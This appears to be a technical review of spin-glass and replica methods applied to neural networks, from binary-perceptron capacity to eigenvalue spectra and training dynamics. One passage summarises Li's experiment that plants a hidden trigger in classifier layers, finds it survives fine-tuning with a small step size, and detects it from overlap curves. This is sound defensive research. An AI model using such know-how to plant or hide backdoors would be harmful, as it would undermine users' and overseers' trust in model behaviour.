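$$\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{1}{n}\log \mathbb{E}\,Z^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over datasets. (A dataset without solutions would make the logarithm infinite, so physicists first allow errors at a price and then raise the price.)

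For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ counts the ways to choose $n$ weight settings, the replicas, that all fit the same dataset. With $n = 2$, two settings whose overlap is $q$ both get a random example right with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin q}{2\pi}$$

The probability that both settings fit a given example is 0.25 for unrelated settings, 0.35 for an overlap $q$ of 0.6, and 0.5 for identical settings. The examples are independent, so the probability that both settings fit all of them is this number raised to the power $P$, which depends on the overlap but not on the individual examples. Similar pairs are scarcer than unrelated pairs but more likely to fit the same data, and in a large network the value of $q$ that best balances these two effects dominates the count.

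With more replicas there is an overlap for every pair. The replica-symmetric assumption sets them all equal, after which $n$ appears in the formula as an ordinary number that can shrink to zero. This last step has no general justification. For the binary perceptron it gives the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, divided by $N$, as

$$s = A(\Gamma) + \alpha\,B(q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Gamma(1-q)$$

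$\Gamma$ is an auxiliary quantity, and $A$ and $B$ are averages over a standard normal random number $z$. $A(\Gamma)$ is the average of $\log\left(e^{z\sqrt{\Gamma}} + e^{-z\sqrt{\Gamma}}\right)$. $B(q)$ is the average of $\log H\left(z\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\right)$, where $H(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds $a$. $q$ and $\Gamma$ take the values that make the expression stationary. Setting both to zero gives $(1-\alpha)\log 2$, the misleading average from before. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) derive the same formula differently in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*. In their derivation, the first term comes from adding one weight to the network, the second from adding examples, and the third is a correction.

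The value of $s$ falls as $\alpha$ grows and reaches zero at about 0.833. Beyond that point the formula gives fewer than one solution, so Krauth and Mézard identified 0.833 as the storage capacity in 1989. A network with 1,000 binary weights can memorise about 833 random examples, compared with about 2,000 for one with 1,000 continuous weights. The overlap at the threshold is about 0.564, so two typical solutions still differ in 22 per cent of their weights.

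The prediction took more than three decades to prove. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that the capacity is at least 0.833, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that it is no larger. Each proof relied on an assumption, supported but not proved by numerical computation, about the sign of an explicit function. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both assumptions with interval arithmetic, which strictly bounds every rounding error. The result holds for both normally distributed and random $\pm1$ inputs.

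In the teacher-student problem, another binary perceptron with random weights, the teacher, supplies the labels, so the teacher's weights are always a solution. According to Zecchina and Perrupato, exponentially many other solutions exist until $\alpha$ reaches about 1.25, and above that the teacher is the only one. A student that fits the data then classifies every new input correctly. The teacher's weights hold $N$ bits and each label supplies at most one, so no method could identify the teacher from fewer than $N$ examples. The threshold, about $1.25N$ examples, is not far above this minimum.

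### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Below these thresholds solutions are plentiful, but most are isolated. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that this is true of all but a vanishing share of the solutions in a large network, at every positive ratio of examples to weights. Moving from such a solution to any other requires flipping a fixed fraction of all the weights at once. In other problems with random constraints, such as random satisfiability (choosing true or false values that satisfy many random clauses), solutions become isolated only when there are enough constraints.

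Flipping one weight of a typical solution almost never gives another solution, because a typical solution gets many examples right only narrowly. The number of these examples grows as $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, and one flip shifts every weighted sum by about as much as the narrowest margins. If a network of 10,000 weights had 50 such examples, each with an independent, even chance of going wrong after a flip, all 50 would stay right with probability $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Even after trying all 10,000 possible flips, the chance of finding another solution would be only about one in $10^{11}$.

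Physicists compare this landscape to a golf course, with tiny holes and no slope leading to them. It also has exponentially many local minima where some errors remain, and these trap algorithms that lower the energy by small random changes. Since the 2000s, researchers have had algorithms that find solutions, even though this landscape suggests that training should fail at any $\alpha$. These include message-passing methods, which repeatedly update an estimate for each weight from the estimates for the others.

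In 2015 Baldassi, Zecchina and colleagues offered an explanation. Besides the isolated solutions there are rare ones in dense clusters, and a calculation that counts every solution equally misses them. Let $\mathcal{N}(W,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a solution $W$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. The local entropy around $W$ is $\frac{1}{N}\log \mathcal{N}(W,d)$. Their calculation counts each solution $\mathcal{N}(W,d)^y$ times, so raising $y$ favours solutions with many others nearby. Suppose a million solutions have one neighbour each and ten solutions have 10,000 neighbours each. At $y=1$ the million contribute $10^6$ to the total and the ten contribute $10^5$. At $y=2$ the million still contribute $10^6$, but the ten contribute $10^9$.

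The replica method gives the local entropy of the densest regions. It is positive at short distances for every $\alpha$ below the capacity, so dense clusters exist as long as solutions do. It also rises steadily with distance until $\alpha$ reaches a certain value, where the replica-symmetric calculation becomes inconsistent. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the conjecture that the dense clusters, connected below this value, break into separate pieces there.

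| Examples per weight | Random labels | Labels from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Dense clusters break up | about 0.77 | about 1.1 |
| No solution left, or only the teacher | about 0.833 | about 1.25 |

The clusters seem to grow around solutions with a large margin, which classify every training example correctly and keep it well away from the decision boundary, so they tolerate small changes to the weights or inputs. Such solutions should also generalise better, since a new input often resembles a training example and a robust classifier gives both the same label.

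### What is proved about hardness

Between 0.77 and 0.833 there are exponentially many solutions, but the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find one. The argument relies on the overlap gap property, which means that any two solutions are either very similar or very different, with no overlaps in some intermediate range. Even rare pairs with intermediate overlap break this property, so the isolation of typical solutions does not by itself make the problem hard.

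The gap can cause stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change little, to fail. Suppose we gradually change the dataset into an unrelated one and run the algorithm at every stage. Its answers move in small steps from the first answer to a very different one, so at some stage the answer must have an intermediate overlap with the first. If no solution for the successive datasets has such an overlap with the first answer, at least one of the answers is not a solution.

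This argument rules out only some classes of algorithm. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) notes that the gap's general role in hardness is still undetermined. Local entropy does not always help either. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) reports that favouring dense regions helps algorithms in several constraint problems but not in random hypergraph bicolouring, where the task is to colour points with two colours so that no specified group is all one colour.

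Some parts of this picture are now theorems. Gong and Li proved that solutions with exponentially many close neighbours make up an exponentially small fraction of the total, as physicists had predicted. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) shows that algorithms that must commit to choices as the data arrive cannot reach isolated solutions. Since nearly all solutions are isolated, any that these algorithms find must be among the rare ones that are not.

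The thresholds of 0.77 and 1.1 remain conjectures. The closest rigorous result is in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, where Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found exactly how well a broad class of stable algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can optimise a perceptron's energy. Their theorem does not directly settle the 0.77 threshold, because it requires an energy that varies continuously with the weighted sums, and the number of errors jumps when a sum changes sign.

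### Why extra weights help

The binary perceptron always has as many weights as inputs, so it cannot show what happens when a network grows while its task stays the same. A 2022 study by Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, which Zecchina and Perrupato review, used a random-features network for this purpose. The first layer multiplies the $D$ inputs by fixed random weights and takes the signs of the results, producing $N$ features. Training adjusts only the $N$ binary weights of the second layer. The labels come from a binary teacher applied to the original $D$ inputs, so increasing $N$ adds weights without changing the teacher or the data.

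| Width of the network | Solutions | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | Cannot fit the data |
| Intermediate | Typical ones isolated, dense clusters separate | Every tested algorithm failed to fit the data |
| Wide | Also a large connected dense region | Algorithms fit the data |

The interpolation transition, where solutions first appear, separates the narrow and intermediate cases. The local-entropy transition, where dense clusters rooted on large-margin solutions merge, separates the intermediate and wide cases. None of the several algorithms tested succeeded before the local-entropy transition, even though solutions already exist in the intermediate case. This is the best evidence in the section that dense regions matter for training, because the theory predicts the width at which algorithms should begin to succeed. However, a better algorithm might succeed at smaller widths,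 and hardness in the intermediate case is a conjecture.

Even in a wide network, exponentially many isolated solutions that generalise poorly outnumber the good ones, and an algorithm would need exponential time to find these isolated solutions. Overparameterisation works in this model by creating a small, connected region of good solutions that algorithms can reach. However, the network's first layer is not trained, so the model leaves out how real networks learn features.

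### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Storage problems study memorisation and teacher-student problems study generalisation, but a useful network does both. English speakers, for example, learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also the exception that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines the two problems. A teacher labels a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples, and the rest get random labels, which stand for isolated facts. The learner does not know which examples are facts.

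During training, the facts are indistinguishable from mislabelled examples. If 10 per cent of examples are facts, about 5 per cent of all labels contradict the rule, since half the random labels agree with it by chance. The facts differ from mislabelled examples in how the network is scored. Farné and colleagues measure the error on new inputs, where the teacher's rule gives the correct label, and also the share of facts the trained network gets wrong. A network that learned the rule perfectly and ignored the exceptions would make no errors on new inputs but get half the facts wrong.

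They analysed a linear classifier, a random-features network and kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts from a weighted comparison with every training example and, for the kernels they studied, is equivalent to a random-features network of infinite width. All three models have continuous weights and a convex loss, with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) that ensures a single best setting. Training therefore finds this setting easily, unlike in the binary perceptron, but it may not serve both purposes.

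Excess capacity makes it possible to memorise the facts. The strength of the penalty and the choice of kernel determine how much of that capacity goes to the rule. Every nonlinear kernel in the study can fit all the training labels when the penalty is close to zero. A larger penalty can improve performance on the rule, but it reduces recall of the facts. With squared error, many kernels can reach the best possible error on the rule if the penalty is right, but far fewer can do so while recalling every fact.

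Farné and colleagues also tried a version of the task built on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, but deeper networks that learned their own features recalled the facts and generalised better. The theory therefore also holds on real images for the models it describes, and the comparison shows how much performance those models lose by keeping their features fixed.

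### A deep network with liquid middle layers

Extending the replica method to many trained layers is hard because an early weight affects the output through every later layer. *From complex to simple* (Yoshino, 2020) treated the outputs of the hidden units as variables alongside the weights, and required each unit's output to be consistent with its inputs. Each layer then interacts directly only with its neighbours and has its own overlaps, which measure how similar two solutions are at that depth.

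The network has $L$ layers of $N$ units with sign outputs and continuous weights, and it must fit $M$ examples with random inputs and random outputs. With few examples, all the overlaps are zero and the solutions form one connected region, which Yoshino calls a liquid. When $M/N$ reaches about 2.03, the layers next to the input and the output turn glassy, and the solutions there split into nested clusters, as in replica symmetry breaking. The next layers inwards turn glassy at about 15.9, and after that each layer further in needs about 2.8 times as much data as the one before. The clusters have fewer levels of nesting in each layer further in, and the middle of a deep enough network stays liquid. Such slow growth of the glassy region would let capacity increase exponentially with depth.

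That last prediction cannot be right for random data, because a counting argument contradicts it. Let $a = M/N$. Varying the $N$ weights of a unit can produce at most about $(ea)^N$ different patterns of outputs on a given set of $M$ inputs, so a network of $NL$ units can produce at most about $(ea)^{N^2L}$. There are $2^{aN^2}$ equally likely sets of random outputs. The network can therefore fit typical data only if $a$ is no larger than $L\log_2(ea)$, which is about 178 for 20 layers. Yoshino's calculations for 20 layers go up to $a = 4{,}000$. They ignore closed loops of interactions between layers, which may well be the cause of the error. Yoshino lists this approximation among the theory's weak points. The objection does not rule out the liquid middle, because the first transitions lie well within the limit and a solution always exists when a teacher provides the labels.

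There is some direct evidence for solid outer layers and a liquid middle. Yoshino simulated pairs of small networks that started from the same state and then changed independently. In a network of 10 layers with 20 units each, the two copies drifted apart faster in the middle than near the ends. Given enough time, they lost all resemblance in every layer, so the glass was temporary, which Yoshino attributes to the small width. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) also reports solid outer layers and liquid middle layers, using benchmark real-world data. That experiment explored the weights by simulating a physical system at a finite temperature instead of training with SGD, so it leaves open whether SGD produces the same layers.

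When a teacher network provides the labels, the student comes to match the teacher in the layers near the input and output but not in the liquid middle layers. Yoshino leaves open how training could make both ends match the same teacher when no information passes between them.

### Reach, and the evidence from flat minima

All the exact results concern random inputs. The proofs of capacity and isolation do not depend much on the distribution of the input numbers, but they need those numbers to be independent, and neighbouring pixels or words are not. The results also describe the limit of infinite size. Gong and Li's theorem, for instance, contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many solutions are isolated in a network of a given size. The isolation results also depend on the weights being binary, since "isolated" has no direct equivalent for continuous weights.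 For those, the nearest equivalent of a dense cluster is a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little.

Zecchina and Perrupato say that the replica picture inspired new training algorithms that perform very well, including sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss the most, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights, which steers training towards flat regions. Entropy-SGD, another of their examples, is closer to the theory because it adds a form of local entropy to the training objective.

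The success of these methods is weak evidence for the theory. The idea that flat minima generalise well dates from the 1990s and has justifications that do not involve replicas, so seeking them would be expected to improve test scores whether or not the theory is right. Sharpness-aware minimisation protects against the worst nearby weights rather than maximising local entropy, which depends on how many nearby weights fit the data. Neither method tests the theory's distinctive claim that training becomes hard at a particular ratio of examples to weights.

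With continuous weights, flatness also depends partly on how the network is parameterized. In the two-weight linear network with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have zero loss, but the curvature in the direction of $w_2$ is $2w_1^2$, which is 2 at the first setting and 200 at the second. Weights in adjacent layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way without changing the function. Binary weights do not allow this rescaling, so the number of neighbouring solutions has a clear meaning in the binary perceptron. The sharpness of a trained network's minimum is ambiguous unless researchers first fix the scale of the weights.

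## Spin-glass measurements on trained networks

Some researchers take a network trained on real images or text and compute the quantities that physicists use to recognise a glass. Unlike calculations on simple networks with random inputs, this approach does not assume that the data are random, but the researchers must decide what to treat as a spin. They must also check that these quantities would differ if the network were not a glass.

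### What would count as replica symmetry breaking

RSB is a claim about the Gibbs distribution, in which a configuration with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$ at temperature $T$. To test it, a physicist fixes the couplings, draws two configurations from this distribution, computes their overlap, and repeats the draw many times to build up an overlap distribution $P(q)$. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains why simulations can check replica theory this way: the probability of an overlap $q$ should equal the fraction of replica pairs that have overlap $q$ in the calculation. For one-step RSB, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the distribution as

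$$P(q) = m\,\delta(q-q_0) + (1-m)\,\delta(q-q_1)$$

so two replicas have overlap $q_0$ with probability $m$ and $q_1$ otherwise. If the configurations fall into four equally likely groups, with an overlap of 0.8 inside a group and 0.1 between groups, then $m$ is 3/4. Further levels of nesting add more values.

Random variation blurs every peak in a small system, so one broad histogram proves little. The experimenter has to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the peaks sharpen. Symmetries can also add peaks unrelated to RSB. For example, flipping every spin in the SK model leaves the energy unchanged, so a peak at overlap $q$ comes with another at $-q$.

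Overlaps among three replicas give a stricter test. In a large glass with RSB, the overlap between replicas 1 and 3 equals the overlap between 1 and 2 half the time, and is otherwise like an independent draw from the average distribution. This is one of the Ghirlanda-Guerra relations. *Supervised Hebbian Learning* (2022) applied both kinds of test to datasets, each at three sizes. For random patterns, the peaks of the overlap distribution sharpened with size, as replica symmetry predicts. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the distribution stayed broad and the Ghirlanda-Guerra relations held. These results describe data rather than trained deep networks, but they set a standard for evidence of RSB.

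### Distances between trained networks

In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues treated a network's weights as the configuration and its loss as the energy. Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 ReLU units. They list four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, but show clustering results only for MNIST.

The first experiments were random walks that added a small random number to every weight of a trained network at each step. The loss stayed flat at first and then climbed, and with step sizes of 0.05 and 0.07 it levelled off at a high value. The trained weights had a magnitude of about 0.1, and random steps of 0.05 add up to a typical drift of 0.1 after four steps, so the loss probably levels off once the noise outweighs the trained weights. The walk accepts every step, whatever the loss, so it does not sample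 the Gibbs distribution and cannot be used to estimate an overlap distribution.

Liao and colleagues next used a symmetry that spin glasses lack. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 64 units has $64!$, or about $10^{89}$, equivalent copies of every solution. They made up to 30 swaps and then measured the test loss along the straight line between the original weights and the swapped ones, averaging over 50 trials. The loss peaked in the middle, and the peak was higher after more swaps and lower in wider networks.

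Both trends can be explained without a spin glass. Halfway along the line, two swapped units both have the average of their original weights, so incoming weights of 3 and −3 both become 0. Thirty swaps can damage at most 60 units, which is 94 per cent of a layer of 64 but only 6 per cent of a layer of 1,024.

The clustering experiment comes closest to RSB. Liao and colleagues trained each network 200 times from different random weights, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They then measured the straight-line distance between every pair of solutions. The distances formed a single bell-shaped peak for networks with up to 256 hidden units, several peaks at 512 units, and five at 1,024. They also ran hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest solutions or groups until all the solutions are in one tree. In an RSB-like tree, the solutions fall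 into tight groups, which join into looser groups at clearly separate distances.

A tree alone is not evidence of nested RSB groups, because hierarchical clustering produces one from any data. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2.1. The algorithm first joins 0 and 1, at distance 1, and then attaches the third point at a single distance, which is 1.6 if it averages the remaining distances of 1.1 and 2.1. The two largest distances in the tree are now equal, as they would be in nested RSB groups, although they were far from equal in the data. Liao and colleagues' matrix of raw distances for the network with 256 units showed no obvious structure, but several clear blocks appeared after they replaced the raw distances with distances between clusters. The blocks they found by the same method at 1,024 units are therefore uninformative. The remaining evidence is the raw distances, which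 do show one clear dark block.

Several peaks in the raw distances are more interesting, but they could have other causes. Suppose some training runs end with weight vectors of length 1 and others with weight vectors of length 1.5, all pointing in unrelated directions. The distances then form three peaks, at 1.41, 1.80 and 2.12, even though no two solutions resemble each other. Comparing directions instead of distances would rule this out. The hidden units must also be matched across solutions, given the $10^{89}$ copies. Liao and colleagues say that they corrected for the symmetry, but the algorithm they cite groups whole solutions and does not specify how to line up the units inside them.

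With SGD, the distances formed a single peak at every width. The loss landscape is the same for both optimisers, so the multiple peaks found with Adam must depend partly on where Adam tends to stop. Replica symmetry breaking (RSB) describes how the Gibbs distribution divides among low-energy regions, but neither optimiser samples that distribution.

Liao and colleagues also compared training with batches of 256 images and batches of 10 per cent of the training set. The smaller batches led to flatter minima and to test accuracy 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points higher. This fits the older idea that flat minima generalise well, but it does not test for spin-glass behaviour.

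### Units as spins

Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, exchanges the roles. Each unit becomes a spin, and the trained weight between two units becomes their coupling:

$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

The sum runs over connected units in neighbouring layers. The spin system resembles a Hopfield network, and its connected units influence each other both ways, whereas the original network passes signals in one direction only. Spins in the same layer do not interact, so the simulation can update a whole layer at once. Li simulates 1,000 replicas at each temperature, with 200 rounds of updates, and averages the absolute value of the overlap over all pairs of replicas. This gives a curve of average overlap against temperature, without using any training or test data.

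Most of the experiments used three layers of 256 units, or 768 spins, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Unrelated replicas of that size have an average absolute overlap of about 0.03. Trained networks had visibly higher overlaps than untrained ones once the temperature fell to 2.5, and the gap widened at lower temperatures. Li found the same difference in layers that classify CIFAR-10 images and in layers that predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. The difference between trained and untrained networks was much larger than the variation between ten networks trained on the same task.

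The curves respond to training in ways that loss and accuracy do not. In the zero-or-one task, the overlap began to rise only after both had levelled off. At steps 792 and 3,168 the training loss was about 0.00015 and the test accuracy was above 99.9 per cent, yet the curves differed. Li also tried properties that matter in practice:

| Property | What Li changed | Effect on the overlap |
|---|---|---|
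| Fitting | Trained on 5 to 20 per cent of the data | Curves closer to those of untrained networks |
| Generalisation | Gave some training images wrong labels | High overlaps lasted to higher temperatures, while test accuracy fell |
| Capacity | Arranged 768 units in 3 to 16 layers | Highest for a balance of depth and width that varied with the task |
| Robustness | Planted a hidden trigger before training | Curve revealed the trigger, and later whether training had removed it |

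The overlap rises both when a network learns more from clean data and when it memorises wrong labels, so a high value alone doesn't indicate good generalisation. It also can't be used to rank tasks by difficulty. When Li gave the networks 32 input numbers per image instead of 10, most tasks with three or more classes produced lower overlaps.

The trigger experiment is the most practical. Li trained layers to give a fixed response to one random input, then rescaled the weights to match ordinary random initial weights. After further training on CIFAR-10 with a very small step size, the network matched a normal one on training loss and test accuracy, but the trigger still caused errors and the network's curve was abnormal. A larger step size removed both the vulnerability and the abnormality. The method worked only when Li fed the trigger directly into the layers under study. A coloured square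 added to the images had no such effect.

Li compared the curves with histograms of the weights, which barely changed, and concluded that simple statistics miss the structure. But the largest singular value, which measures how much a matrix can stretch its input, might reveal it without any simulation of replicas. Suppose training adds a faint rank-one pattern to a 256 × 256 matrix of random weights, moving each weight up or down by a quarter of the standard deviation. The standard deviation grows by only 3 per cent, which is invisible in a histogram. But the pattern's singular value is twice the largest singular value of the random matrix, so the largest singular value of the trained matrix would show the change.

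The measurement also cannot identify RSB because it gives only the average overlap, and Li acknowledges that overlaps have a richer structure than their average. The average is 0.5 if every pair of replicas has an overlap of 0.5, which is replica symmetric, but also if half the pairs have an overlap of 0 and half an overlap of 1, which is not. Rescaling the weights of adjacent layers is a problem here too, because it changes the couplings, and so the curve, without changing the function a ReLU network computes.

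Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, used the same translation but examined which states appear as the system cools. They derived the temperature at which an untrained network becomes a glass with RSB. For layers of equal width it is

$$T_c = \sqrt{2C\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{L+2}\right)}$$

where $L$ is the number of weight matrices between the layers and $C$ is the variance of the starting weights multiplied by the width. With the common choice $C = 2$, three layers freeze at 1.68, and very deep networks at 2.

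After training, the couplings are no longer independent random numbers, so that derivation fails. Barney and colleagues instead used the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations, which give the average direction of each spin for one particular set of couplings. At high temperature the only solution has every spin averaging zero, and other solutions appear when the system freezes. The group trained two networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 512 units. One used ReLU and reached an error of 1.9 per cent, and the other had units that output only ±1 and reached 2.7 per cent.

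Before training, a huge number of solutions appeared at the freezing temperature, as in a glass. Early in training this changed to a single solution and its mirror image, as in an ordinary magnet, except that the pattern of up and down spins comes from the task. The freezing temperature then rose as a power of training time, and the exponent fell at about the time the error stopped falling. With a step size 100 times smaller, the freezing temperature stayed constant for several passes through the data before rising, which showed that the type of freezing changed at about the same time as the rise. A few eigenvalues of the coupling matrix caused this by separating from the rest, much like the faint pattern in the example above.

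This suggests a different reading of Li's curves. Li takes high overlap in trained networks as a sign that many metastable states (local energy minima) are emerging. But if a network has one dominant state, nearly all replicas end up in it or its mirror image, and their absolute overlap is high because the network is no longer in a spin-glass phase. Li's trained networks also depart from the untrained ones at a temperature above 1.68, as expected from the rising freezing temperature. The conflict is not fully settled, since Barney and colleagues examined only temperatures close to freezing, and more states could appear at lower temperatures. The full distribution of overlaps in Li's simulations would help settle it.

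The spin-glass behavior in the untrained networks may come from translating them into spin systems. Winer and Hanin used the network's actual output as the energy and found no replica symmetry breaking in shallow ReLU networks with random weights.

### Power-law tails in the weights

In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to estimate how good a trained layer is from its weights alone, which would help anyone choosing between published models without access to their data. For a layer with an $N \times M$ weight matrix $W$, they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $X = W^\top W/N$. Random weights give eigenvalues in a band with sharp edges. In well-trained layers the band has a long tail, where the density of eigenvalues falls roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Doubling a threshold in the tail halves the number of eigenvalues above it when $\alpha = 2$, and leaves one in eight when $\alpha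 = 4$. Shuffling the entries of a well-trained layer's matrix removes the tail, so the tail comes from how the weights are arranged and not from a few very large ones.

Their derivation adapts the teacher-student problem. The trained layer is the teacher, and the students are random matrices whose eigenvalues follow the same law. The quality of the layer, $\bar{Q}$, is defined through the average squared overlap between teacher and students. Martin and Hinrichs then assume that everything the layer has learned about new data lies in the $\tilde M$ directions that belong to the tail, and that the tail eigenvalues satisfy

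$$\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde M} \ln \tilde\lambda_i = 0$$

so that their product is 1, as with 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125. Under these assumptions, a known result on integrals over random matrices gives

$$\bar{Q}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{\tilde M}\int_{\tilde\lambda_{\min}}^{\tilde\lambda_i} R(z)\,dz$$

where $\tilde\lambda_{\min}$ is the start of the tail and $R$, the R-transform, is a function that encodes the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. A simple model of a tail with $\alpha = 2$ makes $R$ constant, and $\bar{Q}^2$ is then roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue. To get from there to the claim that a smaller $\alpha$ means a better layer, Martin and Hinrichs assume that the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue varies as $1/\alpha$, a step they offer only as an illustration.

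Martin and Hinrichs associate the critical exponent, $\alpha = 2$, with ideal learning. They take this value from earlier surveys of trained networks and acknowledge that the theory does not require it. For a power law, the mean eigenvalue, which equals the mean squared weight, diverges at 2, while the variance already diverges at 3. Martin and Hinrichs instead explain the boundary by saying that the variance becomes infinite below 2. In a real layer both quantities are finite, so an exponent below 2 means that a few directions dominate the layer, which they interpret as overfitting.

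The theory adds the condition that the logarithms sum to zero. With a suitable scale for the weights, some cut-off always satisfies this condition, so satisfying it is not enough. Martin and Hinrichs test whether this cut-off falls where the power law begins, which they find by a separate fit. In a small three-layer network, the two cut-offs converged as $\alpha$ approached 2, and accuracy began to fall beyond that point. Very small batches or large step sizes produced stray large eigenvalues, a low $\alpha$ and worse accuracy. Leaving a layer with too few adjustable weights for the task also pushed $\alpha$ below 2. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions also hold together in many published models, including the image classifiers VGG and ResNet.

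The evidence from language models is less direct. In Falcon-40b every layer had an exponent between 2 and 6, while in Llama-65b many were above 6 and a few below 2. Martin and Hinrichs infer that some of Llama's layers learned too little and that others became overloaded to compensate, but the exponents alone cannot establish that. The fitted exponents are also uncertain, because there are often two almost equally good choices for where the tail of a layer's eigenvalue distribution starts, and they give different exponents.

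The whole derivation uses the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation, which averages the partition function instead of its logarithm. These simplifications avoid the low-temperature regime in which replicas split into groups. Martin and Hinrichs compare overfitted layers with a glass, partly because they respond slowly and retain effects of earlier training, but the formula for quality doesn't depend on networks being glassy.

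### Which results could have gone the other way

| Study | Result that would have counted against a glass | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One typical distance between solutions | One with SGD, several with Adam in wide networks |
| Li | None, since an average overlap can't distinguish a glass from an ordered magnet | Higher overlaps after training |
| Barney and colleagues | A single state at freezing | Many states before training, one after |
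| Martin and Hinrichs | None, since the theory assumes high temperature | Two independent cut-offs that agree near $\alpha = 2$ |

Barney and colleagues ran the clearest test, and their trained networks failed it near freezing. Martin and Hinrichs' theory would have failed a different test if the two cut-offs had disagreed in good models, but that result would not have been evidence about glasses.

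Independent support for these results is uneven. Barney and colleagues confirmed Li's basic finding that training changes the spin system sharply. Like several earlier groups, they also saw eigenvalues break away from the band, but a few isolated eigenvalues do not establish a power law. Martin and Hinrichs mention another group that looked for power laws in weight matrices and found none, a result they attribute to that group's fitting method. Much of the evidence that $\alpha$ tracks the quality of large models comes from Martin and his collaborators, and Martin and Hinrichs caution that their picture may be biased towards the best models. No one seems to have independently checked Liao and colleagues' five peaks. A check would take little compute because the networks are small, and it could compare the directions of the solutions as well as their distances.

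## Slow movement during training

Overlaps and eigenvalues describe the state a network ends up in, but physicists also recognise a glass by how it changes over time. After sudden cooling, a glass keeps changing ever more slowly without quite settling. Training looks similar, since the loss falls fast at first and then by less and less, while the weights drift more slowly. But the two systems may slow down for different reasons, and the reason affects how training can be sped up. Extra noise can push the weights over a barrier in the loss landscape, but it cannot restore a gradient that has shrunk to almost nothing.

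### Barriers and the logarithm of time

Each SGD step is a step down the gradient of the full training loss plus a random error from the choice of batch. If the errors dominate, the weights follow a random walk. Where the loss is flat, the random steps partly cancel, and the distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps, so going twice as far takes four times as many steps.

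Rough ground slows the walk much more. Suppose the barriers within a distance $d$ of the start have a typical height proportional to $d^{\psi}$, with $\psi$ positive. To cross one, the walker needs an unlikely run of uphill kicks, and the wait for such a run grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Hence

$$t \sim e^{c\,d^{\psi}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \sim \left(\frac{\log t}{c}\right)^{1/\psi}$$

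where $c$ is a constant that depends on the strength of the kicks. With $\psi = 1$ and $c = 1$, a distance of 6.9 takes 1,000 steps and a distance of 13.8 takes a million. Going twice as far means squaring the number of steps. Physicists worked out this law in the 1980s, and Durrett proved a version of it for walks on a grid in 1986.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, looked for the same law in neural networks, mainly a 44-layer residual network. During the first phase of training, when the step size is large, the weights' distance from their random starting values grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, whatever the batch size. This corresponds to $\psi = 1$. They then sampled 1,000 points in random directions from the starting weights and found that the typical difference in loss grew linearly with distance, as $\psi = 1$ requires.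 This check is weak, because any smooth surface with a slope gives linear growth over short distances, and a difference in loss between two points does not mean that a barrier separates them.

Large batches let many processors share the work but had seemed to produce networks that generalise worse. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data takes about 391 updates with batches of 128 and only about 12 with batches of 4,096. If a network's distance from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, a large-batch network stays closer to its start after the same number of passes. Hoffer and colleagues reasoned that a flat minimum of width $d$ lies at least a distance $d$ away, so reaching it takes about $e^d$ updates, and the large-batch network stops training too soon.

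They tested this with three successive changes to large-batch training. First, they multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of the large batch size to the small one. Then they computed the averages that normalisation layers use over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch. Finally, they trained for more passes over the data, until the number of updates matched that of small-batch training.

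| Training | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.8% | 73.7% |
| Large batches | 86.1% | 68.2% |
| with larger steps | 89.3% | 69.1% |
| and small normalisation groups | 90.5% | 71.2% |
| and an equal number of updates | 93.1% | 73.6% |

The full recipe gave higher validation accuracy than small-batch training in five of six pairings of network and small-image dataset, and was 0.13 percentage points lower in the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent disadvantage. This conclusion requires only that the number of updates matters, so it holds whether or not barriers exist.

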